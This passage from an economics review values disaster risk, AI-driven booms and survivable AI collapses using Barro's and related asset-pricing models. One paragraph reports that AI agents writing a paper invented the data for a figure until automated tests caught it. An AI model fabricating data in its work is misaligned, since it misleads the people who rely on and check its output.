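(2,452 / 620 + 1 − 0.25) / (1 + 3 × 0.25) = 2.7.

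In the model, managers are acting as if the AI sector had become 2.7 times as productive. That alone would make GDP only about 5 percent larger by 2030, because the sector is still small. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50 percent chance of another such boom in each of two years. One more boom would raise the gain to 20 percent of GDP, and two would raise it to 58 percent. After 2030, they put the chance of a boom at 4 percent a year, based on the high price of American stocks.

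These booms raise the equity premium. The table gives the premium, in percent, on a claim to all consumption. Every column except the first assumes a 4 percent yearly chance of a boom.

| γ | No AI booms | AI is 8% of output | AI is 39% of output | AI dominates the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 1.84 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 3.53 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 1.28 | 3.94 |
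| 6 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.81 | 4.51 |

With γ at 3, the premium rises by about 3 percentage points, but only in the last column, where AI makes up nearly the whole economy. If AI stays at 8 percent of output, the rise is 0.03 points.

A boom raises the premium because shareholders receive their gains when they need them least. In the last column, a boom raises consumption by 93 percent, after which an extra dollar is worth only 14 percent of its usual value to someone with risk aversion (γ) of 3. Investors therefore discount 86 percent of the gain, which adds roughly 0.04 × 0.93 × 0.86 = 3.2 percentage points to the premium. Barro's disaster formula gives the same answer when b is negative, which turns the loss into a gain. However high γ is, such a boom would add less than 4 points, whereas a disaster's contribution keeps growing with γ.

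A higher equity premium therefore need not mean that investors fear a collapse. Suppose the premium rose by 3 percentage points after an AI breakthrough and an economist attributed the rise to a new disaster risk. With γ at 3, the rise would imply about a 0.9 percent chance each year that consumption halves. If the prospect of booms had caused the rise instead, none of the disaster risk in that estimate of q would be real. If historical stock returns already reflect the prospect of booms, the calibrated γ is also too high.

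Interest rates could help distinguish the two cases. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the prospect of booms raises the safe rate by about half a point, whereas a 0.9 percent chance of a halving would lower it by about 3.5 points. Observed yields may rise by less than the model's safe rate because faster growth also makes government debt safer, which Wachter and Wachter estimate could offset 0.2 to 0.4 points of the rise.

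The boom factor measures what managers believe, and they may be wrong. They may be caught up in a bubble, like the companies that laid too much fibre-optic cable in the 1990s. In slides from May 2026, Wachter and Wachter call the alternative to a real boom "the largest misallocation of capital in history". Each company may also be building enough to serve a market that only one of them can win. To check this, Wachter and Wachter treated each company as if it expected to be the only survivor, and still found factors from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle.

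Such a misallocation would be costly, but not a consumption disaster in itself. The forecast spending for 2026 equals 2.4 percent of American GDP, so even if all of it stopped, the direct loss would be far below 10 percent. The model also cannot provide a value for q, because it includes only ordinary disasters, with a yearly chance of 3.6 percent, and no AI-driven collapse.

### A boom that leaves most households poorer

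Total consumption can also boom while the typical household's consumption collapses. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a sudden leap in AI productivity, a "singularity", that raises total consumption by 50 percent but halves the typical household's share. The household's consumption therefore falls by 25 percent (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75). The rest goes to the owners of private AI companies.

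The household would like to insure itself by owning shares in the companies that gain from AI, but it can't, because founders and early investors hold the shares and some of the companies that will gain the most do not exist yet. This idea comes from earlier work on innovation by Nicolae Gârleanu, Leonid Kogan and Stavros Panageas. If the household could buy this equity, it would share in the boom and its consumption would rise by 50 percent.

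Publicly traded AI stocks are the best substitute available. They pay 15 percent of all dividends before the singularity and 32 percent after it. Total dividends also grow by half, so AI dividends become 3.2 times as large, while other companies' dividends grow by only 20 percent. With γ at 4, an extra dollar is worth 0.75^(−4) = 3.2 times as much to the poorer household. Because AI stocks pay the most when the household most needs money, they act as insurance, and investors bid up their price. The table gives the price of each kind of stock divided by its yearly dividend.

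| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes extinction | AI stocks | Other stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

In a model economy with a 1 percent yearly chance of an AI-driven collapse, AI stocks cost twice as much as other stocks relative to their dividends. The typical investor there buys AI stocks out of fear, so their high valuations are not proof of optimism.

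Actual prices cannot confirm this explanation, because investors would also pay more for AI stocks if they expected higher profits. Chen notes that the technology-heavy NASDAQ index has risen about 50 percent more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but part of that reflects faster earnings growth. The model's price levels are also far from that of the S&P 500, which trades at about 94 times its dividends. The model uses power utility, under which greater danger can raise stock prices in general. This is probably why even the other stocks in the table become more expensive as the singularity becomes more likely. The gap between AI stocks and the others depends less on that assumption.

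AI agents wrote most of the paper. Chen gave them a page-and-a-half outline and 25 automated tests, and the agents, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, revised the draft until it passed most of the tests. Chen then corrected a few errors by hand and listed others in a preface. The agents failed to cite several relevant papers, including Andrews and Farboodi's. They treated consumption after extinction as zero, although it would be cleaner to leave it undefined. In early drafts they also made up the data for the opening figure, but the tests detected this.

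The most serious error concerns an extension of the model in which a household can permanently give up part of its consumption to halt AI development. With γ at 10, it gives up 1 percent, even though a singularity is more than twice as likely to help it as to harm it. Chen says that the general proposition behind this example is incorrect as written, because the outline should have excluded extinction, and that the test agents should have noticed. The agents also assigned extinction a utility of zero. In their formula, utility is negative whenever γ is above 1, so the household prefers extinction to life at any level of consumption. The example is not a usable estimate of willingness to pay. The stock prices in the table follow from the model's equations and do not depend on the faulty proposition.

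### Losses that prices and averages miss

If the typical households in this model start with 70 percent of total consumption, as in one of Chen's examples, they consume 70 of every 100 dollars before the singularity and the AI owners consume 30. Afterwards the households consume 52.50 dollars and the owners 97.50. National accounts would show a 50 percent boom. Barro and Ursúa's method, which follows average consumption per person, would not register a disaster, although most people had lost a quarter of their living standard. A valuation with a single representative household would treat the event as a benefit.

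Unlike a war, this kind of collapse leaves the economy with the resources to reverse it. In Chen's model, a tax of about 20 percent on the owners' consumption would restore the households to their old position, even if a tenth of the revenue were wasted. The amount the households would pay to prevent the singularity therefore depends on whether they expect the government to redistribute the gains.

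Asset prices could fail to reflect the risk of such a collapse, since they depend on the expectations of people who trade. Chen assumes that the typical household is the investor who sets stock prices, but many of the people most exposed to losing their wages own few stocks or bonds, so their expectations hardly affect prices. An estimate of q from market data would then measure the danger to investors, who may be the people AI makes richer.

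Extinction is even harder for markets to price. A put option on a stock index pays in a survivable crash if the exchange is still running and the seller can still pay. No contract is worth anything to its owner after extinction, so people have no financial reason to buy protection against it, even though they may care a great deal about avoiding it. Extinction risk can affect prices only by making future payments less likely to matter. In the bond model, a yearly extinction chance of 0.1 percent raises yields by 0.1 percentage points, as does the same chance of extreme abundance. In Chen's model, extinction risk makes AI stocks cheaper, as lower expected profits would.

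## From disaster risk to willingness to pay

Robert Lucas's finding that people would pay almost nothing to get rid of business cycles depends on an assumption about how long bad times last. Lucas treated each year's consumption as a temporary departure from a steady trend, so a bad year does no damage to later ones. The cost of such fluctuations is about half of γ times their variance. With γ at 4 and a typical departure of 2 percent, that comes to

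½ × 4 × 0.02² = 0.0008,

or 0.08 percent of consumption a year.

With the same two numbers, Barro gets 1.6 percent, about twenty times as much, because shocks in his model never fade. If consumption falls by 2 percent this year, it is 2 percent lower in every later year too. This multiplies the loss by roughly the price-dividend ratio, V, which is 20.7 in Barro's calibration.

Barro tested this assumption on GDP data for 19 rich countries. If shocks are permanent, the variance of growth over 20 years should be 20 times the variance over one year. If economies return to a fixed trend, it should be much smaller. The median country matched the prediction for permanent shocks exactly, while the variance in the United States was only 42 percent of the predicted value. American GDP happened to return to its old path after the Depression and the Second World War, unlike GDP in most other countries.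 Lucas's assumption that economies return to a fixed trend therefore fits the United States, the country he studied, better than it fits the others.

Even ordinary recessions may do more harm than Lucas thought. In *Disasters Everywhere*, Jordà, Schularick and Taylor (2020) found that extreme growth rates have been more common in advanced economies since 1870 than a bell curve predicts, and that all business cycles resemble small disasters. They estimate that households would give up about 15 percent of consumption to avoid such cycles, even with low risk aversion.

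Barro instead adds large disasters, following Atkeson and Phelan's principle that a model should be used to value risk only if it roughly matches the market price of risk. On this account, shareholders are paid almost entirely for bearing disaster risk, which a model with only ordinary fluctuations, permanent or not, would leave out.

### Barro's calculation

The calculation starts with V. Let ρ be people's impatience, the yearly rate at which they discount future well-being, and let g be average growth with disasters included. Barro's formula can then be arranged as

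1/V = ρ − (1−θ) × [g − ½γσ² − pD],

where

D = [E(1−b)^(1−γ) − 1] / (γ−1) − E(b).

The expression in square brackets is a growth rate adjusted for risk, and pD is the deduction for disasters. With γ = 4, the 60 disasters in Barro's data give D = (4.05 − 1)/3 − 0.29 = 0.727. Multiplying by p = 0.017 gives pD = 0.0124, so people dislike the risk of disaster as much as losing 1.24 percentage points of growth every year. The deduction for ordinary fluctuations is 0.08 percentage points.

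Barro sets θ at 0.5 and chooses a ρ of 0.052 so that bills return 1 percent. This gives

1/V = 0.052 − 0.5 × [0.020 − 0.0008 − 0.0124] = 0.0486,

or a V of 20.7 with unrounded inputs. Taking out the disaster term raises V to 23.74.

The next step converts this change in price into a change in well-being. In Barro's model, well-being rises and falls with C × V^(1/(1−θ)), where C is current consumption. People are therefore equally well off with the risk and without it if the fall in C exactly offsets the rise in V:

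willingness to pay = 1 − (V with the risk / V without it)^(1/(1−θ)).

When θ is 0.5, the exponent is 2, and willingness to pay is 1 − (20.7/23.74)² = 24.0 percent of GDP every year from now on. The exponent is needed because prices understate the gain. When prospects improve, people feel richer and want to consume more now, which holds down the price of claims on the future. A 1 percent rise in V therefore reflects a gain of about 2 percent.

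Investors can roughly observe V with the risk, but no market trades claims on a world without disasters. V without the risk therefore has to come from a model, however good the market data are.

The 24.0 percent estimate also keeps average growth at 2 percent, as if the losses from disasters continued but arrived in small, predictable amounts. But preventing disasters would stop those losses, which average 0.49 percent of consumption a year. With that added growth, V rises to 25.2 and willingness to pay rises to 32.5 percent, or 35.7 percent if people can also save and invest more in the safer world. The figures that include the growth effect are the relevant ones for a policy that prevents collapses.

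### How much depends on γ and θ

The table shows Barro's results for different values of γ, with θ at 0.5. The last column adds the growth effect. Barro reports the first figure in that column, and the others follow from his formula.

| γ | V | Willingness to pay, average growth unchanged | Willingness to pay, average growth rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20.7 | 24.0% | 32.5% |
| 3.5 | 18.7 | 16.1% | 24% |
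| 3 | 18.7 | 11.8% | 20% |
| 1 | 37.1 | 4.6% | 22% |

The payment for risk alone falls by half when γ drops from 4 to 3. The last column varies less because even people who hardly mind risk will pay to avoid losing consumption. It rises again in the bottom row because V is much higher there, so each year's loss reduces a more highly valued future. Barro advises against relying on results for γ below 3.5, where the model's equity premium is too low.

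Barro calculates that people would give up 60 percent of output to remove the risk if γ is 3 and p is 4.1 percent, which give the same premium as the baseline values of 4 and 1.7 percent. This implies a V of about 47, more than twice the baseline of 20.7. If V stays at 20.7, the formula gives about 30 percent, close to the baseline result of 24 percent. So errors in γ and p largely cancel here, provided the calculation also matches the level of stock prices.

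Barro bases θ on a study by Jonathan Gruber, who compared people facing different taxes on capital income and estimated the intertemporal elasticity of substitution, 1/θ, at about 2. Studies of how national consumption responds to interest rates usually find values well below 1, but Barro considers those estimates biased toward zero because interest rates often move with uncertainty, which itself affects saving. The choice of θ matters little as long as V is held fixed. With γ at 4, willingness to pay is 24.7 percent when θ is 0.25, 22.6 percent when θ is 1, and 17.3 percent when θ is 4.

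Whether the losses are permanent matters more. Barro notes that a single disaster size of about 40 percent has roughly the same effect as the historical mix. If every disaster were a permanent 40 percent fall, the formula would put willingness to pay, with the growth effect, at 38 percent. If half of each loss were instead recovered quickly enough to ignore, as the estimates of Nakamura and colleagues roughly suggest, willingness to pay would be 11 percent. Raising γ to 6.4, the value required to explain the premium in their model with recoveries, would raise it only to about 15 percent.

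### The 20 percent in the abstract

The abstracts give a different number. Barro's 2009 article says that society would willingly give up "around 20 percent" of GDP each year, and the 2007 working paper says "as much as 20%", although the working paper's main text gives 24.0 and 32.5 percent.

Barro does not explain the 20 percent figure, but it probably comes from an earlier paper. *On the Welfare Costs of Consumption Uncertainty* (Barro 2006) used power utility, with γ and θ both equal to 4, and found a willingness to pay of 16.7 percent, or 20.9 percent with the growth effect. Its abstract rounds this to "about 20%". Barro may have kept the figure when he changed the model. Or he may have chosen 20 percent as a compromise, since it lies halfway between the newer results for γ at 3.5 and at 4.

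### Disasters not yet seen

Barro writes that lower values of p or b would represent protection against a repeat of the world wars or the Depression, and also against disasters "not yet seen", at least in the twentieth century, such as nuclear conflicts, asteroid collisions, tsunamis and epidemics. The calculation supports this reading because it does not depend on what causes a disaster.

The 24 percent, however, is the payment for removing disasters as frequent and as large as those in the record. The payment would be higher if unseen dangers add to that risk, but not if the record already includes a fair sample of such surprises.

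In Barro's model with the growth effect, small reductions in the yearly probability of disaster are worth about 2.1 percent of GDP a year per 0.1 percentage point, if the disasters have the historical mix of sizes. The value per point falls as the reduction gets larger, so removing the full 1.7 points is worth 32.5 percent of GDP a year, rather than the 36 percent implied by the rate for small reductions. All these figures count lost consumption but not deaths.

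### Catastrophes inferred from investment

The dangers that people worry about most may have no historical record from which to estimate their probability. For forty years, for example, the worst threat to the American economy was nuclear war with the Soviet Union, which never happened. Pindyck and Wang (2009), in *The Economic and Policy Consequences of Catastrophes*, therefore tried to infer the risk of catastrophe from what firms and households do.

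In Pindyck and Wang's model, output depends on a stock of capital that includes skills and know-how as well as machines. Catastrophes arrive at random and permanently destroy part of it. Fear of catastrophes affects how much firms invest and how much the stock market values their capital relative to the cost of building it, as well as the returns on stocks and bills. Pindyck and Wang look for the frequency and average size of catastrophes that make all these quantities fit American data since the Second World War. They criticize Barro's version with saving because it predicts that people invest three times as much as they consume, which is roughly the reverse of what they do.

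Pindyck and Wang express willingness to pay as a permanent tax on consumption, which in their model does not discourage work or investment. A tax of 10 percent reduces well-being as much as losing 10 percent of the capital stock today.

The method gives unstable answers. A draft from January 2011 estimated about 1.5 catastrophes a century, with an average loss of about 30 percent, which resembles Barro's historical record. The version published in 2013 estimated about 0.7 a year, or 70 a century. Combined with the 57 percent chance of losing at least 15 percent of capital within fifty years, that rate implies an average loss of only about 4 percent. One likely reason for the change is that the published version was also fitted to the shape of the distribution of stock returns, including how often extreme returns occur, and bad months for stocks are much more common than economic collapses.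 The implied elasticity of substitution also rose, from below 0.5 to above 1.

*Preventing Controversial Catastrophes* (Baker, Hollifield and Osambela, 2018) slightly adjusts the published calibration, to 0.76 shocks a year, and finds that people would accept a permanent tax of 55.7 percent to eliminate these small, frequent shocks. But the shocks destroy about 3 percent of the capital stock in an average year, six times the average loss in Barro's model, so much of the 55.7 percent is what people would pay for faster growth. The figure is weak evidence about the value of avoiding a great collapse, because a single shock in this calibration almost never destroys half the capital.

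### When there is more than one catastrophe

A society that would pay 24 percent of its income to avoid one danger cannot pay the same for each of five. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2014, published in 2015) shows that, affordability aside, averting every catastrophe can leave people worse off than averting only some, even when the benefit of averting each one exceeds its cost.

Take two independent catastrophes. People would give up 60 percent of consumption to remove the larger one while the smaller remains, and 20 percent to remove the smaller while the larger remains. The actual costs are 20 percent and 10 percent of consumption, so each project passes its own test. Martin and Pindyck use power utility, here with γ at 3. In their model the willingness to pay for removing both, w, satisfies

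(1−w)^(1−γ) = (1−0.6)^(1−γ) + (1−0.2)^(1−γ) − 1 = 6.25 + 1.56 − 1 = 6.81,

which makes w 61.7 percent, barely more than for the larger catastrophe alone. The next table compares the choices. Its last column gives the rise in consumption that would do people as much good as the policy, after they have paid for it.

| Catastrophes averted | Cost, as a share of consumption | Equivalent rise in consumption |
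|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 0% |
| Smaller only | 10% | 12.5% |
| Larger only | 20% | 100% |
| Both | 28% | 88% |

Averting only the larger catastrophe is best. People would pay as much as 20 percent to remove the smaller one because, while the larger one is still possible, they could become much poorer, and poorer people suffer more from any further loss. Once the larger one is averted, removing the smaller one is worth only about 4 percent of their remaining consumption, which is less than the 10 percent it costs.

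A government also can't always start with the best project and work down the list. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, with γ at 2, a government faces one large catastrophe and two identical smaller ones. If it could avert only one, it should choose the large one, which is worth a 33 percent rise in consumption. Averting all three is worth 37 percent, but averting only the two smaller ones is worth 41 percent.

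The usual test works for a single small project, but not for many such projects together. Suppose a country faces many small catastrophes, and averting each one is worth 2 percent of consumption and costs 1.5 percent. The country should avert about 17 if γ is 2, 9 if γ is 3 and 6 if γ is 4.

Martin and Pindyck chose power utility for simplicity, and the choice drives these results. They describe the interaction as depending on risk aversion, but under power utility θ equals γ, and Barro's more general formula shows that θ is the parameter responsible. In that formula each kind of disaster adds its own term to 1/V, so the rule for combining two catastrophes becomes

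(1−w)^(1−θ) = (1−w₁)^(1−θ) + (1−w₂)^(1−θ) − 1,

where w₁ and w₂ are the separate willingness to pay for each. With θ at 3 this is the calculation above. With Barro's θ of 0.5, the same 60 and 20 percent give a joint willingness to pay of 72 percent. Averting both catastrophes is then worth a 159 percent rise in consumption, compared with 100 percent for the larger alone, so the country should avert both. Removing one danger raises the value that people put on the future, which gives them more reason to protect it from the other.

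The two approaches therefore differ on whether existing dangers raise or lower a society's willingness to pay to avoid a new one. Existing dangers raise it when θ is above 1 and lower it when θ is below 1. When θ is 1 they make no difference, and each project can be judged separately. Barro prefers a θ below 1, mainly because bad news should lower stock prices, and this would make protection against different catastrophes complementary. But estimates of the elasticity vary widely, so the choice of θ is far from settled.

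Under either assumption, partial protection is worth more than a proportional share of the value of full protection. Halving the yearly probability of the larger catastrophe in the example is worth 47 percent of consumption with θ at 3 and 33 percent with θ at 0.5. Both figures are more than half of the 60 percent that people would pay to eliminate the risk.

### Disagreement about the probability

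All these models assume that everyone agrees on the risk, whereas Baker and colleagues divide the population into optimists and pessimists with equal voting power. Pessimists think shocks are about three times as frequent as optimists do, a gap chosen to match the spread of professional forecasts of American growth. Both groups agree on how much damage a shock does. They can trade, so pessimists buy disaster insurance from optimists.

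Baker and colleagues then ask what tax both groups would vote for. The table compares the results with those for a population whose members agree, in a model that otherwise fits the same data.

| Policy | Everyone agrees | Groups disagree, with side payments | Groups disagree, without side payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shocks still occur but do almost no damage | 55.3% | 46.1% | 43.3% |
| Shocks never occur | 55.7% | 38.1% | 33.8% |

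Private insurance accounts for much of the reduction, because pessimists have already insured themselves and optimists expect to profit from selling the insurance. For the same reason, people would pay less to abolish shocks than to make them harmless. If shocks still occur, the two groups can keep betting on them, and each expects to win. Without side payments to compensate whichever group gains less, the tax has to be acceptable to the more reluctant group, and willingness to pay for abolishing shocks falls by about 40 percent in all.

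Support for prevention also rises sharply after a disaster, even though nobody in the model learns anything from it. The optimists pay out on the insurance they sold, so wealth moves to the pessimists, and the price at which both groups would agree to a policy goes up.

Disagreement about disasters does not make them less harmful. Insurance moves a loss from one person to another without making it smaller, and the two groups cannot both be right about their expected winnings. The calculation shows what voters would accept, which may be less than what would be good for them. It also assumes that everyone can buy insurance and that sellers always pay. In a collapse severe enough to bankrupt the sellers, or for households with no assets to trade, private insurance would be worth much less and public prevention correspondingly more. The effect of disagreement on willingness to pay also depends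 on the elasticity of substitution. It is close to zero when the elasticity is about 1, and below 1 disagreement may raise willingness to pay.

### Not knowing how long it will last

Barro's disasters end instantly, but people in a real disaster do not know when it will end. *Disasters with Unobservable Duration and Frequency* (Acharya, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) models an economy that alternates between normal times and disasters. During a disaster, people lose about 4 percent of their wealth a year. They estimate the chance that it will end soon, but they may be unsure of their estimate.

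This uncertainty increases a disaster's expected duration. Suppose a disaster has a 50 percent chance of ending each year, so it lasts two years on average. If people instead think the chance is equally likely to be 10 or 90 percent, the average chance is still 50 percent, but the expected duration is the average of 10 years and 1.1 years, or about five and a half years. The longer the disaster continues, the more likely the 10 percent chance seems. In a June 2020 Deutsche Bank survey, 4 percent of market participants said an effective Covid-19 vaccine would never arrive.

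The effect on willingness to pay is large. The next table shows the share of wealth that people would give up to end a disaster immediately, when new disasters begin at a rate of about 1 percent a year. Because consumption in the model is proportional to wealth, giving up a share of wealth once is much like giving up that share of consumption permanently.

| Estimated yearly rate at which the disaster ends | Rates known | Rates uncertain |
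|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.8% | 34.0% |
| 50% | 9.0% | 28.8% |
| 100% | 4.6% | 23.5% |

In the middle row, people would pay 23.4 percent of their wealth just to learn the true rates, even though the disaster would continue. So research into how a disaster works can be worth nearly as much as a way to end it.

These figures are for a γ of 4 and an elasticity of substitution of 1.5. With an elasticity of 0.2, the value of ending the disaster in the middle row rises from 9.3 percent when the rates are known to 80.8 percent when they are not, because people who strongly prefer steady consumption cut their spending drastically in case the disaster never ends. This result reflects the assumed preferences more than the disasters themselves, but uncertainty about duration raises the payment in every case Acharya and colleagues report.

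Before a disaster, uncertainty can have the opposite effect. If people do not know how often disasters begin, each year without one makes them think disasters are rarer, and they give more weight to the possibility that none will ever come. They may then spend less on preparation and insurance than they would if they knew the true frequency. In one example, with γ close to 1, people who are very unsure of the frequency spend nothing on preparation, while somewhat better-informed people spend more than 6 percent of their wealth. With γ at 2, people would in some cases give up as much as 2.1 percent of their wealth to avoid finding out how frequent disasters are.

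This second effect is weaker. With γ at 4, the value of knowing the frequency in advance is close to zero in most cases, and when both frequency and duration are uncertain, duration usually matters more. Still, in the model, willingness to pay measured in calm years could be a poor guide to what the same people would pay once a disaster had begun. This is because they have seen many years without a disaster, not because they are irrational or forgetful. Anyone asked to pay to prevent a collapse that has never happened is in the same position.

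## A worked valuation of a survivable AI collapse

Barro's formula can be used to estimate the value of avoiding a survivable AI collapse if that risk is added to the wars and depressions the formula already covers. The figures below are illustrative calculations based on the formula, not published estimates. They use a range of values for q, the yearly probability of a collapse, because neither the historical record nor asset prices provide a value for it.

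### A danger that is present every year

Suppose that in every year from now on there is a chance q that AI permanently destroys a fraction b of consumption. Each kind of disaster adds its own term to 1/V in Barro's model, so the new danger raises 1/V by q × k, where

k = [0.5 / (γ−1)] × [(1−b)^(1−γ) − 1].

The 0.5 is 1 − θ, with θ at 0.5. The share of consumption that people would give up every year to remove the danger is then

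willingness to pay = 1 − 1/(1 + Vqk)².

The calculation sets V, the price-dividend ratio without the AI danger, at the baseline of 20.7. It assumes a collapse that halves consumption (b = 0.5), with γ at 4 and q at 0.1 percent a year. Then (1−b)^(1−γ) is 8, k is 0.5/3 × 7 = 1.167, and Vqk is 20.7 × 0.001 × 1.167 = 0.0242. Willingness to pay is 1 − 1/1.0242² = 4.7 percent.

A 1-in-1,000 chance of collapse lowers expected consumption by 0.05 percent in the first year, and a collapse also lowers consumption in every later year. Multiplying by V to count those years gives about 1.0 percent, which is what someone indifferent to risk would pay. The other 3.7 percentage points come from risk aversion.

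The table gives willingness to pay for other sizes of collapse, with q still at 0.1 percent.

| γ | b = 30% | b = 50% | b = 70% | b = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9% | 2.0% | 4.7% | 16% |
| 3 | 1.1% | 3.0% | 9.7% | 56% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 4.7% | 21% | 95% |

The choice between a γ of 2 and a γ of 4 hardly affects the valuation for a 30 percent collapse, but it changes the valuation for a 70 percent collapse more than fourfold. The 90 percent column is suspect because no country in the historical record lost that much, and the result depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the utility function.

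All twelve figures use a V of 20.7 so that only γ and b vary. In Barro's calibration, V is 18.7 when γ is 3, which would lower the payment to avoid a halving from 3.0 percent to 2.7 percent. Whether stock prices already reflect some fear of AI also makes little difference. If the observed 20.7 already reflects the danger, the payment to avoid a halving at γ = 4 is 4.8 percent instead of 4.7 percent.

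Uncertainty about the size of the collapse matters much more. Suppose an AI collapse would be equally likely to destroy 30 or 70 percent of consumption. With γ at 4, people would pay 11.9 percent to remove the danger, two and a half times what they would pay if the collapse were known to destroy 50 percent, the average of the two. Most of that value comes from the 70 percent case. An analyst who replaces a range of possible collapses with a single average one will therefore underestimate the value of avoiding a collapse.

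### A danger that passes

Some AI dangers may not recur every year. A country might hand its power grids and payment systems over to AI once, and the changeover either causes a collapse or goes safely. If the probability of collapse is P and people learn the outcome immediately, then

willingness to pay = 1 − [1 + P × ((1−b)^(1−γ) − 1)]^(1/(1−γ)).

V and θ do not appear, because the payment and the collapse both lower consumption by a fixed proportion in every future year, so people only have to compare a small certain cut with a small chance of a large one. The next table sets P at 1 percent and gives the payment as a share of every future year's consumption.

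| γ | b = 30% | b = 50% | b = 70% | b = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 4.7% | 29% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 2.2% | 9.8% | 55% |

It is odd to pay forever to avoid a single gamble, but this makes the figures comparable with the earlier ones. Giving up 2.2 percent of consumption forever costs roughly as much as giving up 5.8 percent for ten years.

Eliminating a recurring hazard of q a year is worth about as much as eliminating a one-time risk with a probability of V × q. A yearly chance of 0.1 percent is equivalent to a one-time risk of about 2 percent. The 2 percent figure is far less than the total chance of a collapse over the coming centuries because the model gives distant years little weight.

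A danger that lasts for a limited period, perhaps until engineers learn to make AI systems reliable, falls between these cases. With γ at 4 and a 0.1 percent yearly chance of a halving, people would pay 1.8 percent of consumption if the danger lasted ten years, 3.3 percent if it lasted 25, and 4.7 percent if it never ended.

### If consumption partly recovers

The remaining variations start from that 4.7 percent payment, which removes a permanent 0.1 percent yearly chance of a lasting halving when γ is 4.

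If people eventually recover half of what they lost, the lasting loss is 25 percent and the payment falls to 0.9 percent. It falls by more than half because a 25 percent loss does much less than half the harm of a 50 percent loss. This figure excludes the larger losses people bear before the recovery is complete. If half of the remaining gap closes each year, as Nakamura and colleagues estimate for past disasters, including those losses raises the payment to about 1.1 percent.

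Again ignoring the transition, the payment is 1.4 percent at the γ of 6.4 that Nakamura and colleagues need in their model with recoveries. They compare models at that γ and conclude that economic fluctuations cost substantially less when disasters unfold gradually and consumption recovers than when disasters are instant and permanent.

The higher γ of 6.4 has a much greater effect on the valuation if an AI collapse would be permanent, unlike past disasters. At that value, people would pay 14 percent of consumption to remove a 0.1 percent yearly chance of a permanent halving. Combining a γ of 6.4 with permanent disasters does not fit the historical record, since Nakamura and colleagues find that instant, permanent disasters would then produce an equity premium ten times as large as in their own model. The combination can still describe a new danger. The valuation therefore depends more on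 whether an economy could rebuild after an AI collapse than on whether γ is 4 or 6.4.

### If a boom comes first

AI may make people much richer before anything goes wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* surveyed a panel of AI experts in June and July 2026 about growth in advanced economies. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects growth of 5 percent a year in 2050, compared with about 2 percent over the past two decades, and sees a one-in-ten chance of at least 10 percent. At 5 percent a year, consumption doubles in about 14 years.

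If a collapse halved consumption after it had doubled, people would return to their original level of consumption. The amount they would pay to avoid the collapse depends on what happens to the boom.

If a policy prevents the collapse and keeps the boom, the payment is still 4.7 percent of consumption, because only proportional losses matter in the model. That percentage is worth twice as many dollars after consumption has doubled. If θ is below 1, faster expected growth also raises the percentage. With growth of 5 percent forever instead of 2 percent, V would rise to about 30 and the payment to 6.7 percent, because people would have a more valuable future to protect. If θ is above 1, faster growth lowers the payment.

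If the only way to prevent the collapse is to give up the boom too, people would pay nothing, because the boom and collapse together would give them years of higher consumption and leave them no worse off than before. A 70 percent collapse after a doubling would leave consumption 40 percent below its original level, and people would pay at most 2.5 percent to avoid the whole sequence, instead of 21 percent. Slowing AI down is therefore worth much less than making it safer, at least for collapses that people survive.

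That comparison assumes that people do not suffer more from returning to their old living standard after getting used to a higher one, though under the habit theory they would. It also assumes that they can return to the old economy. If companies had closed the factories and offices that AI replaced and nobody remembered how to run them, a collapse after a boom could be deeper than one before the boom.

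### If only typical households lose

In Chen's example, AI raises total consumption by half but cuts the typical household's consumption by a quarter. The event can recur in the model, halving the household's remaining share each time, so the formula for a recurring hazard applies. With γ at 4, households would give up 0.9 percent of their own consumption to prevent the event if its yearly chance is 0.1 percent, and 8.8 percent if its yearly chance is 1 percent.

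A calculation based on average consumption gives the opposite answer. At the lower probability, the average person would agree to a policy that ruled out the event only if compensated with 0.5 percent more consumption every year.

The calculation can instead treat the two groups separately. Suppose households start with 70 percent of all consumption and the owners of AI companies with 30 percent. The households would pay the equivalent of 0.66 percent of total consumption to prevent the event, and the owners, whose consumption would more than triple if it happened, would want 0.20 percent in compensation. The households could therefore compensate the owners and still be better off, even though the policy gives up an economic boom. Barro leaves sudden booms out of his model because risk-averse people value a large gain much less than they fear a large loss.

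This depends heavily on γ. At a γ of 2, the households would pay 0.48 percent of total consumption and the owners would want 0.43 percent, so the two amounts almost cancel.

### If policy removes only part of the risk

No realistic policy would eliminate the danger, but a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see each other's reasoning, gives some idea of how much policy might reduce it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts about the probability of catastrophic harm over five years. For harm from dangerous AI capabilities, the average estimate was 21.5 percent if current practices continue and 12 percent if governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. For weapons and cyberattacks, the averages were 21 and 12 percent.

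These probabilities can't be used as values of q, because a loss of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic, which is only about 0.1 percent of one year's world GDP. The proportional reduction, about 44 percent, may be more informative, but Saeri and colleagues did not specify the policies, so each expert may have imagined different ones. If policy removed 44 percent of the yearly chance of a halving, people would pay 2.1 percent of consumption for it instead of 4.7 percent.

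Making a collapse milder can be worth more than making it less likely. Cutting the yearly chance of a halving from 0.1 to 0.05 percent is worth 2.3 percent of consumption. Leaving the chance at 0.1 percent but limiting the fall to 30 percent is worth 3.4 percent, nearly three quarters of the value of removing the danger. At a γ of 2 the difference is smaller, with limiting the fall worth 1.2 percent and cutting the chance worth 1.0 percent. Spare transformers, manual controls for power grids, and payment systems that work offline would limit the damage whatever caused the collapse.

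### How likely a collapse must be to justify spending 1 percent of GDP

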